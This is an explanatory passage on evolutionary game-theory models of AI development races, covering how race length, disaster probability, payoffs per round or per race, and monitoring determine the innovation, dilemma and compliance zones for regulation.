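A pocket calculator is enough for two strategies, but three or more are easier with software. Fernández Domingos (2020) wrote EGTtools, a free Python library, and he and Han used it for the model that accompanies their experiment. The library covers the replicator equation, fixation probabilities and stationary distributions. The user supplies the payoff table, with the developer's own strategy in the rows and the rival's in the columns, then the population size and β.

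The EGTtools documentation recommends the PairwiseComparison class over the older StochDynamics because it runs faster. StochDynamics sets the mutation probability to 0 by default, and at that setting it applies the rare-mutation shortcut. The shortcut is right for reproducing *To Regulate or Not* but wrong for a population whose members often experiment with other strategies.

*To Regulate or Not* defines ρ with the existing strategy as the first subscript and the newcomer as the second, but reverses this order in the formula for moving between uniform populations. Programming both formulas as written reverses the result. The standard example can be used to check a program, since the population should end up unsafe at p_r = 0.6.

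Values of β are hard to compare between papers because β depends on the unit of the payoffs. If payoffs are measured in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, β has to be 1,000 times as large to have the same effect. *To Regulate or Not* averages a developer's payoff over its rivals, whereas Traulsen and colleagues add the payoffs up, so with 100 developers the same β is 99 times as strong in their version. Fernández Domingos and Han also use totals, so their best-fitting β of 0.01 does not mean that people are ten times less attentive to payoffs than the developers in the original model.

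The rare-mutation shortcut is also misleading when the replicator equation predicts a stable mix. According to Traulsen and Hauert, the time until one strategy disappears from such a mix grows exponentially with the population size and with the intensity of selection. A large population may therefore contain both strategies for a very long time, while the shortcut describes it as switching between uniform states. This is a reason to check the signs of G_S and G_U before relying on the shortcut.

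If the all-safe state has a share of 81% in the stationary distribution, a population that kept copying and experimenting under unchanged conditions would spend 81% of a very long period in that state. This is not a forecast for one particular race. It does not mean that 81% of developers are careful at any given time, or that the next race has an 81% chance of being safe. *Humans Are More Diverse* uses the evolutionary model only as a qualitative benchmark because a language model playing against itself is not a sample from an evolving population. Two companies racing each other once are not such a sample either.

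## Telling a short-term race from a long-term one

Most of the results so far assume a race of 100 rounds, in which the prize is worth far more than the sales made along the way. If the race is much longer and nothing else changes, safe behaviour can win even at a disaster probability of 0.6. An analyst therefore has to determine whether a race is short-term or long-term before identifying its zones.

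*To Regulate or Not* treats a race as short-term when the prize per round, B/W, is far above the round revenue b, and as long-term when B/W is far below b. In the standard example, B/W equals b at W = 2,500. At W = 100, B/W is 100, or 25 times b. At W = 1,000,000, it is 0.01, or 1/400 of b.

### A ratio, not a date

Comparing B/W with b is the same as comparing B with W × b, which is roughly what both developers earn from the market over the whole race. In the 100-round example, the prize is 10,000 and the market earnings are only 400.

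Suppose a breakthrough is ten years away and would be worth $1 trillion, while intermediate products bring in $2 billion a year. The prize is 50 times the $20 billion those products will bring in by then, so this is a short-term race even though it lasts a decade. A race that ends next year is long-term if the prize is $1 billion and intermediate products already bring in $20 billion a year.

In the model, multiplying the prize B and the number of rounds W by the same number leaves the payoffs almost unchanged. A race of a million rounds for a prize of 100 million has practically the same result as a race of 100 rounds for a prize of 10,000. The length of a round does not matter either, because shorter rounds raise W and lower the benefit per round, b, by the same factor.

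In The Conversation, the researchers advised regulators to establish how long each race is likely to last and to regulate accordingly. But a regulator who knows when a race will end, and not the size of the prize or the market, cannot tell whether the race is short-term or long-term.

### An uncertain finish

Nobody knows in advance when a race will end, but the payoff formulas take the number of rounds, W, as given. In Han's 2023 version, the race continues after each round with probability ω, and W is the average length, 1/(1 − ω). An ω of 0.9996 gives 2,500 rounds, and 0.999999 gives a million. The length was also uncertain in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, where each round after the fifth had a 20% chance of ending the race.

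In that version, a race can be much shorter or longer than average. If ω is 0.99, half of all races end within 69 rounds, but about 5% last more than 300. An analyst can therefore learn little about W from the length of one finished race.

A constant ω also means that the expected number of remaining rounds never falls. After 200 rounds, the developers can still expect another 100. Real projects usually get closer to completion as work accumulates. When they do, an analyst should count only the remaining rounds and the revenue still to come. A race that began as long-term can become short-term because most of the work is done.

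### From short races to long ones

The researchers varied the race length, W, from 10 to 1,000,000 while keeping the probability of disaster, p_r, at 0.6 and p_fo at 0.1. Always-unsafe developers dominated short races, while always-safe and conditionally safe developers dominated long ones. When p_r was above about 0.8, always-unsafe developers disappeared at every race length.

The change does not happen at W = 2,500, where B/W equals b. The figures in the rest of this discussion come from putting the standard values, with p_fo at 0.1, into the published formulas, and are not themselves published results.

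In the risk-dominance test at p_r = 0.6, the prize gives always-unsafe developers an advantage of 0.4 × B/W, which shrinks as the race gets longer. The round payoffs give always-safe developers an advantage of 0.184, regardless of the race's length. Always-safe development therefore becomes risk-dominant when W exceeds about 21,700, where the prize per round, B/W, is about a ninth of b.

Conditionally safe developers become risk-dominant over always-unsafe developers in a much shorter race than always-safe developers do, at a W of about 2,900. Because they copy an unsafe rival's behaviour, they earn about 1.98 per round against it, whereas an always-safe developer earns 0.84. This raises their advantage from the round payoffs to about 1.4.

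Between 2,900 and 21,700 rounds, the prediction depends on whether careful developers retaliate. The next table shows the share of time in which all 100 developers in a population play always-unsafe, at β = 0.1.

| W | B/W | Only always-safe and always-unsafe available | All three strategies available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 4 | 99.9% | 79% |
| 5,000 | 2 | 96% | 14% |
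| 10,000 | 1 | 75% | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 29% | 2% |

At W = 10,000, adding the conditional strategy cuts the all-unsafe share from 75% to 5%. Always-unsafe developers can still displace always-safe ones, but conditionally safe developers soon displace the always-unsafe ones.

The early change at 2,900 rounds is fragile, however, because the payoff table omits any disaster risk for a conditionally safe developer that copies an always-unsafe rival. If that developer ran a risk in proportion to its unsafe rounds, it would not become risk-dominant until about 19,200 rounds. Most of the gap between the two thresholds would disappear, and carelessness would be favoured up to a much higher number of rounds.

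No single value of W divides short races from long ones, because the transition also depends on how dangerous unsafe development is. At p_r = 0.7, the conditional strategy becomes risk-dominant at about 980 rounds and the always-safe strategy at about 2,900. At p_r = 0.5, the conditional strategy becomes risk-dominant only at about 6,300 rounds, and the always-safe strategy never does.

### Race length and the common good

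Race length also affects which behaviour developers collectively prefer. With SS and UU again standing for the round payoffs when both developers are safe and when both are unsafe, a population of safe developers earns more than a population of unsafe ones when:

p_r > 1 − (B + 2W × SS) / (sB + 2W × UU)

With p_fo at 0.1, SS is 1 and UU is 1.98, which gives these thresholds:

| W | Disaster probability above which safety is collectively preferred |
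|---|---|
| 100 | 0.337 |
| 2,500 | 0.398 |
| 10,000 | 0.451 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.494 |

Skipping precautions benefits the group mainly by bringing the prize sooner in a short race, and by saving the cost of the precautions in a long race, where the prize hardly counts. In this example the saving is large compared with the revenue from each round, so it takes a higher risk of disaster to outweigh it.

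At p_r = 0.6, developers as a group are better off acting safely however long the race is, and a longer race changes only which behaviour spreads. It moves the race from the dilemma zone, where a rule that forces safety helps, to the compliance zone, where the rule is unnecessary. At p_r = 0.4, developers as a group are better off acting safely in races shorter than about 2,660 rounds and unsafely in longer ones.

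### Does the exact date matter?

According to *To Regulate or Not*, it matters whether developers can win the race early or late, but the exact timing is not crucial. This holds at the extremes, where a forecast of the race's length that is wrong by a factor of ten barely changes the collective threshold. Shortening a race from 100 rounds to 10 lowers the threshold only from 0.337 to 0.334, and lengthening it from 100,000 to 1,000,000 raises it only from 0.489 to 0.494.

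Misjudging the length of a race can do a great deal of harm when that length is in the middle range. With all three strategies available, doubling W, the number of rounds, from 2,500 to 5,000 cuts the all-unsafe share from 79% to 14%. The range between the two risk-dominance thresholds is also wide. If 2,900 rounds took four years, 21,700 would take about 30, and many real forecasts could fall inside a range like that.

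Later work has done little to cover races that fall between short-term and long-term. For instance, Cimpeanu and colleagues' findings about networks of developers apply only to the two extremes.

### Believed and actual timelines

Developers who learn by imitation don't need to forecast anything, because they copy those who earn more, and those earnings already depend on the actual length of the race. But a race for a particular breakthrough happens only once, and developers have to choose between speed and safety before anyone has won, so they can only act on what they believe about the prize (B) and the length of the race (W).

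An analyst may therefore need both the value of W that developers believe, to predict their behaviour, and the best estimate of the actual value, to judge whether that behaviour is good for the group. Suppose developers expect a race to last 100 rounds when it will last 10,000, and this belief leads them to behave carelessly. If p_r is 0.4, an analyst who shares their belief will recommend a safety rule, because 0.4 is above the threshold of 0.337 for a 100-round race. But the threshold for the actual race is 0.451, so the rule would lower the developers' payoffs. If p_r is 0.6, the rule raises their payoffs whichever length is right.

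A developer can believe that a race is short and still be careful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that timelines are uncertain and that very capable AI before 2030 is plausible. It concludes that leading developers need safety measures they can put in place at any time.

Beliefs about timelines also differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as affordable AI that outperforms most professionals at non-physical work. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Those dates are 13 and 39 years after the survey, so the two waits differ by a factor of three within a typical expert's forecast.

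Other forecasters expect a different milestone much sooner than the survey's. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted in November that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. The two forecasts are not directly comparable, but developers who plan around one or the other could easily disagree about which regime they are in. The model cannot represent this disagreement because it gives every developer the same B and W.

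It is unclear whose forecast a regulator should use. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Experts, professional-grade forecasters and the public mostly underestimated the speed of progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. If that pattern continues, a regulator who relies on outside experts will tend to overestimate W and may mistake a short-term race for a long-term one.

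### Races that change regime

Expectations can also change quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after his previous forecast. By November, he and his colleagues had also brought forward their forecasts for AI researchers, a milestone he had earlier given a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

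If developers halve their estimate of W, the prize per round doubles. A race where the prize per round was already 25 times b stays short-term, but a race near the middle, between short-term and long-term, could go from mostly safe to mostly unsafe.

The prize and the revenue can change as well. News that a breakthrough would be worth more than people thought makes a race more short-term, even if the finish is no closer. Growing sales of intermediate products make a race more long-term, and this can happen even as the finish approaches, provided that b rises faster than W falls.

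*To Regulate or Not* also points out that unsafe work could lengthen a race, for instance if repeated scandals set the field back, whereas the model treats the race's length, W, as independent of what developers do. A goal like AGI may also result from several races with different time-scales. An analyst who treats them as one race could call the whole effort long-term and overlook a short-term race over one component.

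When the estimates are this uncertain, it is safer to run the calculation for both the shortest and the longest plausible W, with matching values of B and b. If both lead to the same advice, the exact date does not matter. If they don't, the analyst should use the full formulas instead of the simplified versions meant for very short or very long races, and report the value of W at which the advice changes.

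## Finding the zones of a short-term race

In a short-term race, the prize is so large that an analyst can ignore the market revenue and the cost of the precautions. Where the zones lie then depends only on the speed s and the disaster probability p_r, two of the seven quantities in the payoff table.

### Deriving the two boundaries

When two safe developers race each other, each wins half the prize in W rounds, or B/(2W) per round. With this amount as the unit, the payoffs per round become:

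| | Against always-safe | Against always-unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always-safe | 1 | 0 |
| Always-unsafe | 2s × (1 − p_r) | s × (1 − p_r) |

An always-unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half the prize against another unsafe one. It finishes s times as fast as a safe developer and keeps its winnings with probability 1 − p_r.

Developers collectively prefer safety when 1 is greater than s × (1 − p_r), which means:

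p_r > 1 − 1/s

The right side is the fraction of the race's rounds that unsafe developers save. If s is 1.5, they finish in 67 rounds instead of 100, saving a third of the rounds, so the group is better off being safe once the disaster probability exceeds one third.

In the risk-dominance test, the safe developer's total against the two kinds of rival is 1 + 0 = 1, and the unsafe developer's is 2s × (1 − p_r) + s × (1 − p_r), or 3s × (1 − p_r). Imitation therefore selects safety when:

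p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

The 3 is the number of half-prizes an unsafe developer wins over two races, one against a safe rival and one against an unsafe one. A safe developer wins only one half-prize over the same two races. The group gains from being safe once the chance of avoiding disaster falls to a certain level, but imitation does not favour safety until it falls to a third of that level.

| Speed s | Developers collectively prefer safety above | Imitation selects safety above | Width of the dilemma zone |
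|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.13 |

Both boundaries rise with the speed s, so a larger s can move a race from one zone to another even if the risk p_r stays the same. At p_r = 0.85, a race is in the compliance zone when s = 1.5, the dilemma zone when s = 3, and the innovation zone when s = 7.

An analyst can find a race's zone without the table by multiplying s by the chance of avoiding disaster, 1 − p_r. The race is in the innovation zone if the result is above 1, the dilemma zone if it is between 1/3 and 1, and the compliance zone if it is below 1/3. For example, if s is 1.5 and p_r is 0.6, the result is 0.6, so the race is in the dilemma zone.

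These formulas are approximations, and the one for imitation loses accuracy quickly as the prize per round shrinks relative to the round revenue b. In the standard example, with p_fo at 0.5, the error is only about 0.01. If the same race lasts 1,000 rounds, the prize per round is still 2.5 times b, but the boundary drops to 0.69. The simplified formula is accurate enough to use only when the prize per round is at least tens of times b.

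### The three zones

The next table shows each developer's average payoff per round in the standard example, where s is 1.5 and p_fo is 0.5.

| p_r | Payoff if all are safe | Payoff if all are unsafe | Behaviour that spreads | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 51 | 68.9 | UNSAFE | Innovation |
| 0.30 | 51 | 53.6 | UNSAFE | Innovation |
| 0.60 | 51 | 30.6 | UNSAFE | Dilemma |
| 0.75 | 51 | 19.1 | UNSAFE | Dilemma |
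| 0.90 | 51 | 7.7 | SAFE | Compliance |

At p_r = 0.6, *To Regulate or Not* finds the population always-unsafe 100% of the time. Over a whole race, two safe developers earn 5,100 each. Two unsafe developers would also earn 5,100 each if nothing went wrong, but each has a 60% chance of losing it all, so its expected payoff is 2,040.

Within the dilemma zone, the loss is close to zero at the lower boundary and grows with the disaster probability p_r, until unsafe developers earn only about a third of what safe ones would. Beyond the upper boundary, imitation favours safety and the loss disappears. Developers therefore lose most by being unsafe in races just below the upper boundary. A small error in estimating p_r matters a great deal there, because it can make the worst case in the model look like one that needs no rule.

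At p_r = 0.9, the population alternates between the always-safe and conditionally safe strategies. Nobody works unsafely, so the payoff stays at 51 regardless of how fast unsafe work would be.

The innovation zone produces the highest payoffs of the three zones, especially when the risk is low and the speed is high. At p_r = 0.1, unsafe developers earn 69 per round when s is 1.5 and about 226 when s is 5. A rule forcing them all to be safe would reduce their payoff to 51. These payoffs exclude harm to outsiders. With more than two teams, the dilemma zone covers part of the two-team compliance zone.

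### Why reciprocity fails

In many repeated games, the threat of retaliation deters selfish players, because they would miss out on more in later rounds than they gain in the first. The threat does not deter them in a short-term race, where most of the payoff comes at the end.

A conditionally safe developer falls half a step behind in the first round. Both developers advance at the same speed after that, so it never catches up and gets none of the prize.

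Retaliation hardly hurts the rival. Without detection, it lowers the rival's market revenue from 2.4 to 2 per round, while the prize is worth 150 per round. When the probability of detection, p_fo, is 0.5, retaliation even helps the rival, raising its revenue from 1.2 to 1.5, because inspectors or journalists sometimes catch the retaliating developer, which leaves the rival with the whole market.

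When only the prize counts, conditionally safe and always-safe developers both earn 1 unit against a careful rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Both strategies therefore have the same boundary, 1 − 1/(3s).

Retaliation works much better if it slows the rival down. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* models safe developers who punish an UNSAFE move by cutting the rival's speed, which also cuts their own by the same amount. If the cut is large enough to halt both developers, the race never ends and neither wins the prize. Unsafe developers can then win only against each other. Their total in the risk-dominance test falls from 3s × (1 − p_r) to s × (1 − p_r), and safety becomes risk-dominant throughout the dilemma zone.

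The failure of reciprocity also depends on how the model treats a close finish. In the standard example, the unsafe developer reaches the goal after 66.7 rounds and the conditionally safe one after 67. That gap, about ten days if a round lasts a month, determines who gets the prize. The conditionally safe developer finishes less than one round behind for any value of s.

Suppose that such a close finish counted as a tie. The two developers would share the prize, and the conditionally safe one would run nearly the same risk of disaster as its rival, because it played UNSAFE in all but one round. Each would earn about s × (1 − p_r). The condition for conditional safety to be risk-dominant would then be:

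1 + s × (1 − p_r) > 2s × (1 − p_r)

This simplifies to p_r > 1 − 1/s, the same boundary as for the group's interest. Selection would favour conditionally safe developers over always-unsafe ones throughout the dilemma zone, although always-safe developers would remain as vulnerable as before. This calculation is not in the published papers. It gives some support to the objection in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that AI development need not be a winner-takes-all contest. If a close second can expect a good share of the market, the threat of retaliation may be enough to keep developers careful.

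A developer can also avoid falling behind by starting with UNSAFE and copying its rival afterwards. Fernández Domingos and Han include this strategy in their experiment's evolutionary model and note that earlier AI race models often omit it. With strong selection, it is the most successful strategy at a maximum risk of 0.6. But it does not make the race safer, because two developers who both use it copy each other's opening move and play UNSAFE until the end.

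### Payoffs per round or per race

The innovation zone depends on the choice to average payoffs per round. Two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones only because this averaging makes the same prize count for more when it is won sooner.

To see how much this matters, an analyst can count the total payoff of each race. With half the prize as the unit, the table becomes:

| | Against always-safe | Against always-unsafe |
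|---|---|---|
| Always-safe | 1 | 0 |
| Always-unsafe | 2 × (1 − p_r) | 1 − p_r |

The speed s no longer appears in either condition, because being faster still decides who wins but does not make the prize worth more. Developers now collectively prefer safety when 1 > 1 − p_r, which is true for any disaster probability p_r above zero. Imitation selects safety when 1 > 3(1 − p_r), which means p_r must exceed 2/3. The published papers do not make this comparison.

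When payoffs are counted per race, a short-term race has no innovation zone, and the dilemma zone runs from p_r = 0 to 0.67. At p_r = 0.2 and s = 1.5, a rule that forces safety lowers developers' payoffs when counted per round but raises them when counted per race. Switching from per-round to per-race counting also moves the race at p_r = 0.7 from the dilemma zone to the compliance zone, where the rule is unnecessary. The results at p_r = 0.6 and 0.9 stay the same.

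The smaller payoffs make little difference to this. With p_fo at 0.5, the totals for two safe and two unsafe developers are both exactly 5,100 before any losses from a disaster. Without detection, the unsafe pair's total is 33 higher, and developers collectively prefer safety once p_r is above 0.65%.

Much of the case against regulating short races depends on counting gains per round rather than per race. In simulations reported by Han, Santos and colleagues in *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development*, punishing every developer who took risks stifled useful innovation whenever the gain from speed was greater than the risk. If we count gains per race, speed by itself doesn't benefit the group, and a short race for a large prize offers hardly any useful innovation for punishment to stifle.

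Fernández Domingos and Han count total payoffs in their model. The race ends at random, after nine rounds on average, so playing UNSAFE helps a participant to win but does not end the race sooner. Putting their payoffs into the two tests gives boundaries of about 0.13 and 0.66. The first is above zero because the race is short and the prize is only 100, so the cost of nine safe rounds is noticeable. The second is almost exactly the 2/3 from the simplified calculation and also fits their evolutionary model, in which strategies that begin with UNSAFE do best at maximum risks of 0.1 and 0.6 and conditional safety does best at 0.9, provided selection is strong.

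### When finishing sooner is worth more

Counting payoffs per round is right for developers who start another race as soon as one ends. At p_r = 0.2, two unsafe developers expect 4,080 each from a race, less than the 5,100 each that two safe ones earn. But in 200 rounds the unsafe pair can run three races and the safe pair only two, so the unsafe developers earn 12,240 each on average and the safe ones 10,200. *Interaction rates, vital rates, background fitness and replicator dynamics* describes the same effect in biology, where a strategy that earns less from each encounter can leave more offspring by taking part in more encounters.

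*Revisiting the "fallacy of averages" in ecology* (Broom, Cressman and Křivan, 2019) shows that when one activity follows another, such a rate should be calculated as the expected gain divided by the expected time. In one of its examples, an animal spends three minutes in an empty patch and then five minutes in a patch where it finds six units of food. Its rate is 6/8, or 0.75 units per minute. Averaging the rates in the two patches, 0 and 1.2, gives 0.6, which is too low because the animal spends more time in the better patch.

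The race model has a similar error if its developers race one after another. It weights every rival equally in a developer's average, although a safe developer spends 100 rounds racing a safe rival and only 67 racing an unsafe one. The longer, profitable races should therefore have more weight.

The length of races also affects which developers race each other. Křivan and Cressman explain this effect in *Interaction times change evolutionary outcomes* for animals that form new pairs when old ones split up. Safe developers in long races with each other are not available for new races, so unsafe developers are over-represented among those looking for a rival.

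The two corrections partly offset each other. In a short race with s = 1.5 and equal numbers of safe and unsafe developers, applying both makes the two groups earn the same when p_r is about 0.75, compared with 0.78 in the published model. The boundary for the collective interest stays at 0.33, because all races take equally long when everyone behaves alike. The published zones are therefore nearly right for developers who race repeatedly.

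This defence assumes that a developer can enter the next race after a disaster. If a disaster put the developer out of business, an unsafe developer with a p_r of 0.2 would average four successful races before the one that ruined it, while a safe developer could continue indefinitely. Running more races per year might then not be an advantage.

The other defence, which applies even to a race that takes place only once, is that money is usually worth more when it arrives sooner, because its owner can invest it. Let v be the value of a prize at the unsafe finishing time divided by its value at the safe finishing time. Replacing s with v in the two formulas gives the boundaries for any degree of impatience. Counting totals is the case where v is 1, and counting per round is the case where v equals s.

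The next table does this for s = 1.5, with two examples in which a prize loses value at 10% a year. If safe developers take three years to finish a race, unsafe developers finish one year earlier, so v is 1.1.

| How the analyst values time | v | Developers collectively prefer safety above | Imitation selects safety above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total payoff per race | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Three-year race, 10% a year | 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
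| Ten-year race, 10% a year | 1.37 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Payoff per round | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 |

Ordinary impatience thus justifies most of the innovation zone in a ten-year race, but only a small part of it in a three-year race. For the whole zone to be justified in the three-year race, developers would have to value a prize 50% more if it came a year earlier.

### Choosing the measure for a real race

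Counting per round probably suits products that follow one another quickly, such as AI for digital marketing. A team that finishes one such tool can start on the next, and a failed product need not ruin the company. The race among chip builders that Han and colleagues mention is probably similar, since one generation of chips follows another. A patent race also fits if the firm has other inventions for the same engineers to work on.

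Total payoffs fit better when the race happens once and the winner keeps a lasting advantage, such as a race between countries to develop a decisive weapon or a race to AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. The winner would have no comparable race to move on to, and a disaster might leave nobody able to try again.

Medical races fall in between. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* suggests that its model also applies to firms that cut corners in clinical trials to be first with a cure for cancer, and to the race for a Covid-19 vaccine. A cancer drug would sell for many years, so a modest discount on later profits seems about right. In a pandemic, most of the demand for a vaccine, and most of the prestige of developing it, may be gone after a few months. In that case v could be higher than s, and the innovation zone would be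 larger than the published one.

An analyst who is unsure which measure fits can work out the zones with both. For s = 1.5, under both measures the race is in the dilemma zone when p_r is between 0.33 and 0.67, and in the compliance zone when p_r is above 0.78. The measures give different zones only when p_r is below 0.33 or between 0.67 and 0.78.

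## Finding the zones of a long-term race

In a long-term race, an analyst can ignore the prize. The zones depend mostly on the cost of the precautions (c) and the detection probability (p_fo), which hardly matter in a short-term race. The speed (s) loses most of its influence.

### Deriving the three boundaries

As W grows, every term containing B/W shrinks towards zero. The careful first round of a conditionally safe developer also stops mattering, because it is one round among hundreds of thousands. In the notation of the round payoffs, the table for the whole race becomes:

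| | Against always-safe | Against always-unsafe | Against conditionally safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-safe | SS | SU | SS |
| Always-unsafe | (1 − p_r) × US | (1 − p_r) × UU | (1 − p_r) × UU |
| Conditionally safe | SS | UU | SS |

An always-unsafe developer earns US, the payoff for outpacing a careful rival, only against always-safe developers. A conditionally safe rival retaliates from the second round, so both then earn UU.

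Developers collectively prefer safety when SS is greater than (1 − p_r) × UU, or:

p_r > 1 − (b − 2c) / (b × (1 − p_fo²))

The speed s does not appear, because two equally fast developers split the market evenly however fast they are.

The conditionally safe strategy is risk-dominant over the always-unsafe one when SS + UU > 2 × (1 − p_r) × UU. Solving for p_r gives exactly half the collective threshold, because the disaster probability counts twice in this comparison. It lowers an always-unsafe developer's payoff against both a conditionally safe rival and another always-unsafe one, but doesn't lower a conditionally safe developer's payoff against either.

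For the always-safe strategy, the condition is SS + SU > (1 − p_r) × (US + UU), so its threshold is:

p_r > 1 − (SS + SU) / (US + UU)

These formulas come from *To Regulate or Not*. With the standard values (b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5), they give the following thresholds, where "any" means the condition holds even if disasters never happen.

| p_fo | Developers collectively prefer safety above | Conditionally safe beats always-unsafe above | Always-safe beats always-unsafe above |
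|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.636 |
| 0.1 | 0.495 | 0.247 | 0.556 |
| 0.3 | 0.451 | 0.225 | 0.337 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.167 | any |
| 0.7 | 0.020 | 0.010 | any |
| 0.9 | any | any | any |

Detection helps always-safe developers most because they never lose revenue to it, whereas conditionally safe developers do when they retaliate. Conditional safety is therefore the more robust strategy when monitoring is weak. In the standard example, unconditional safety becomes more robust once p_fo exceeds about 0.38.

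In a long race, the always-safe threshold depends on speed because a faster rival takes a larger share of each round's revenue. If s rises from 1.5 to 3 at a p_fo of 0.1, that threshold rises from 0.556 to 0.722. *To Regulate or Not* describes speed as irrelevant to the zones of a long race, but this is true only of the collective and conditional thresholds.

### The reversed dilemma

With p_fo at 0.1, a long race is in the innovation zone when p_r is below about 0.25 and in the compliance zone when it is above about 0.5. In the dilemma zone between these values, safe behaviour spreads although developers would earn more if all of them were unsafe, which is the reverse of the dilemma in a short race.

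At p_r = 0.4, the population in *To Regulate or Not* spends 70% of its time with everyone conditionally safe, 17% with everyone always-safe and 13% with everyone always-unsafe. When p_fo is 0.9, the always-unsafe strategy disappears.

Reciprocity produces most of the safety in the weakly monitored case. A lone always-unsafe developer has about a 3% probability of taking over an always-safe population, three times what chance alone would give it. But once unsafe developers have taken over, a lone conditionally safe developer has about a 6% probability of displacing them, while a lone unsafe developer has only a 0.3% probability of taking over a conditionally safe population. (These three probabilities are calculated from the published formulas and are not published results.) Retaliation works here, though it achieved nothing in a short race, because there is no prize for the unsafe developer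 to win.

The paper suggests encouraging risk-taking and monitoring less in this zone, so that developers move towards the behaviour with the higher payoff. The difference in payoff is small compared with the standard short race. At p_r = 0.4, developers earn 1 per round if all are safe and about 1.19 if all are unsafe. In the standard short race at p_r = 0.6, unsafe behaviour lowers each developer's payoff by about 20 per round. A 19% gain would still matter to a real company, and the gain ranges from 49% near the lower end of the zone to zero at the upper end. A regulator who slightly misjudges p_r near the upper boundary therefore does little harm in either direction, whereas in a short race this mistake does the most harm at the upper boundary.

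Even these figures may overstate the loss, because they compare two uniform populations. When p_r is below the collective threshold, the replicator equation predicts a stable mix of conditionally safe and always-unsafe developers, because each strategy does better than the other when it is rare. The conditionally safe share equals p_r divided by the collective threshold, or 81% when p_r is 0.4 and p_fo is 0.1.

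In that mix, everybody earns about 1.19, the same as in an entirely unsafe population. The always-unsafe developers earn (1 − p_r) × UU against either kind of rival, and the mix is stable only when the other developers earn the same. So in a very large population, the reversed dilemma would leave developers no worse off. This result does not appear in the published papers. With 100 developers and β at 0.1, chance soon ends the mix, and the conditionally safe developers usually take over, but with 1,000 developers and β at 1, the mix would last a very long time.

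### What monitoring does to payoffs

*To Regulate or Not* finds that average payoffs fall as monitoring increases if the probability of disaster is low or intermediate. A regulator's potential gain from monitoring less depends on where the race is in the dilemma zone.

Suppose p_r is 0.2 and p_fo is 0.5. The race is then in the dilemma zone, and an entirely unsafe population would earn 1.2 per round. Cutting p_fo to 0.1 moves the race into the innovation zone and raises its earnings to 1.58, because developers lose fewer sales to detection.

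At p_r = 0.4, there is much less to gain from abolishing detection. Lowering p_fo from 0.1 to 0 leaves the race in the dilemma zone. In a calculation with the standard values, the population's time in the all-unsafe state rises only from 13% to about 14%, and the average payoff rises by less than 1%. Conditionally safe developers restrain the others with or without inspection. Heavy monitoring removes unsafe behaviour entirely and lowers the average payoff only slightly, from about 1.03 to 1.

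When p_r is high, the average payoff in the model is highest at an intermediate level of monitoring. Some detection helps remove the remaining unsafe developers. Very strict detection also punishes conditionally safe developers for retaliating, which weakens their resistance to unsafe newcomers. But the peak is almost flat. At p_r = 0.6, the average payoff is about 0.998 without detection, and it stays within 0.1% of 1.005 once p_fo reaches 0.3. These differences are too small to support a recommendation, especially since the model includes no inspection costs.

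The results above assume that a detected developer loses one round of revenue. A real company might lose its licence or its reputation for much longer. An appendix to *To Regulate or Not* considers a developer that also earns nothing from the market in the rounds after it is detected. In a short race this changes nothing, since the developer can still win the prize. In a long race, a penalty that lasts for a substantial part of the race has the same effect as certain detection in every round, however small p_fo is.

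Shorter penalties also matter. By the appendix's formula, a penalty of ten rounds at a p_fo of 0.1 cuts unsafe revenue by about 35%, which lowers the collective threshold from 0.495 to about 0.22. A penalty of 50 rounds cuts unsafe revenue by 80%, and developers then collectively prefer safety at any level of risk. An analyst therefore needs to know how long customers and regulators stay away from a developer after a scandal, as well as how often scandals are discovered.

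### If retaliation carries a risk

The conditional threshold is half the collective one only because the payoff table charges a conditionally safe developer nothing for the risk of its unsafe rounds. If it bore the same risk as an always-unsafe rival, it would earn (1 − p_r) × UU against that rival instead of UU, and the condition for risk-dominance would become:

SS + (1 − p_r) × UU > 2 × (1 − p_r) × UU

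This simplifies to SS > (1 − p_r) × UU, which is also the condition for developers to collectively prefer safety. The two boundaries coincide at every level of detection, so conditionally safe developers no longer resist unsafe ones when the group would be better off unsafe.

With p_fo at 0.1, the reversed dilemma disappears. At p_r = 0.4, the all-unsafe share rises from 13% to nearly three quarters, which places the race in the innovation zone. A regulator would not need to encourage risk-taking, because most developers would already take risks. The stable mix also disappears. The published papers include neither this calculation nor the one for p_fo = 0.5 below.

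The omission may be deliberate. In the punishment version of the race in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, as in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, an unsafe developer that loses the race faces no risk of disaster.

The rule that only the winner bears the risk makes sense if the danger comes from the breakthrough itself, since only the winner launches it. The rule is harder to defend in a long-term race, where developers earn money from products already on sale and nobody reaches the goal for a very long time. If two companies have been selling equally careless driver-assistance software for years, a ruinous accident could happen to either, so it would be odd to exempt the one that is slightly behind. For most long races, assuming that both companies bear the risk seems the better default.

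A different reversed dilemma remains after this correction when monitoring is stronger. Suppose p_fo is 0.5 and p_r is 0.2. Developers would earn 1.2 per round if all were unsafe and 1 if all were safe. But always-safe developers earn a total of 2.8 against an always-safe and an always-unsafe rival, while always-unsafe developers earn 2.16, so safety spreads. Even when conditionally safe developers bear their full risk, the population is entirely unsafe only about a tenth of the time.

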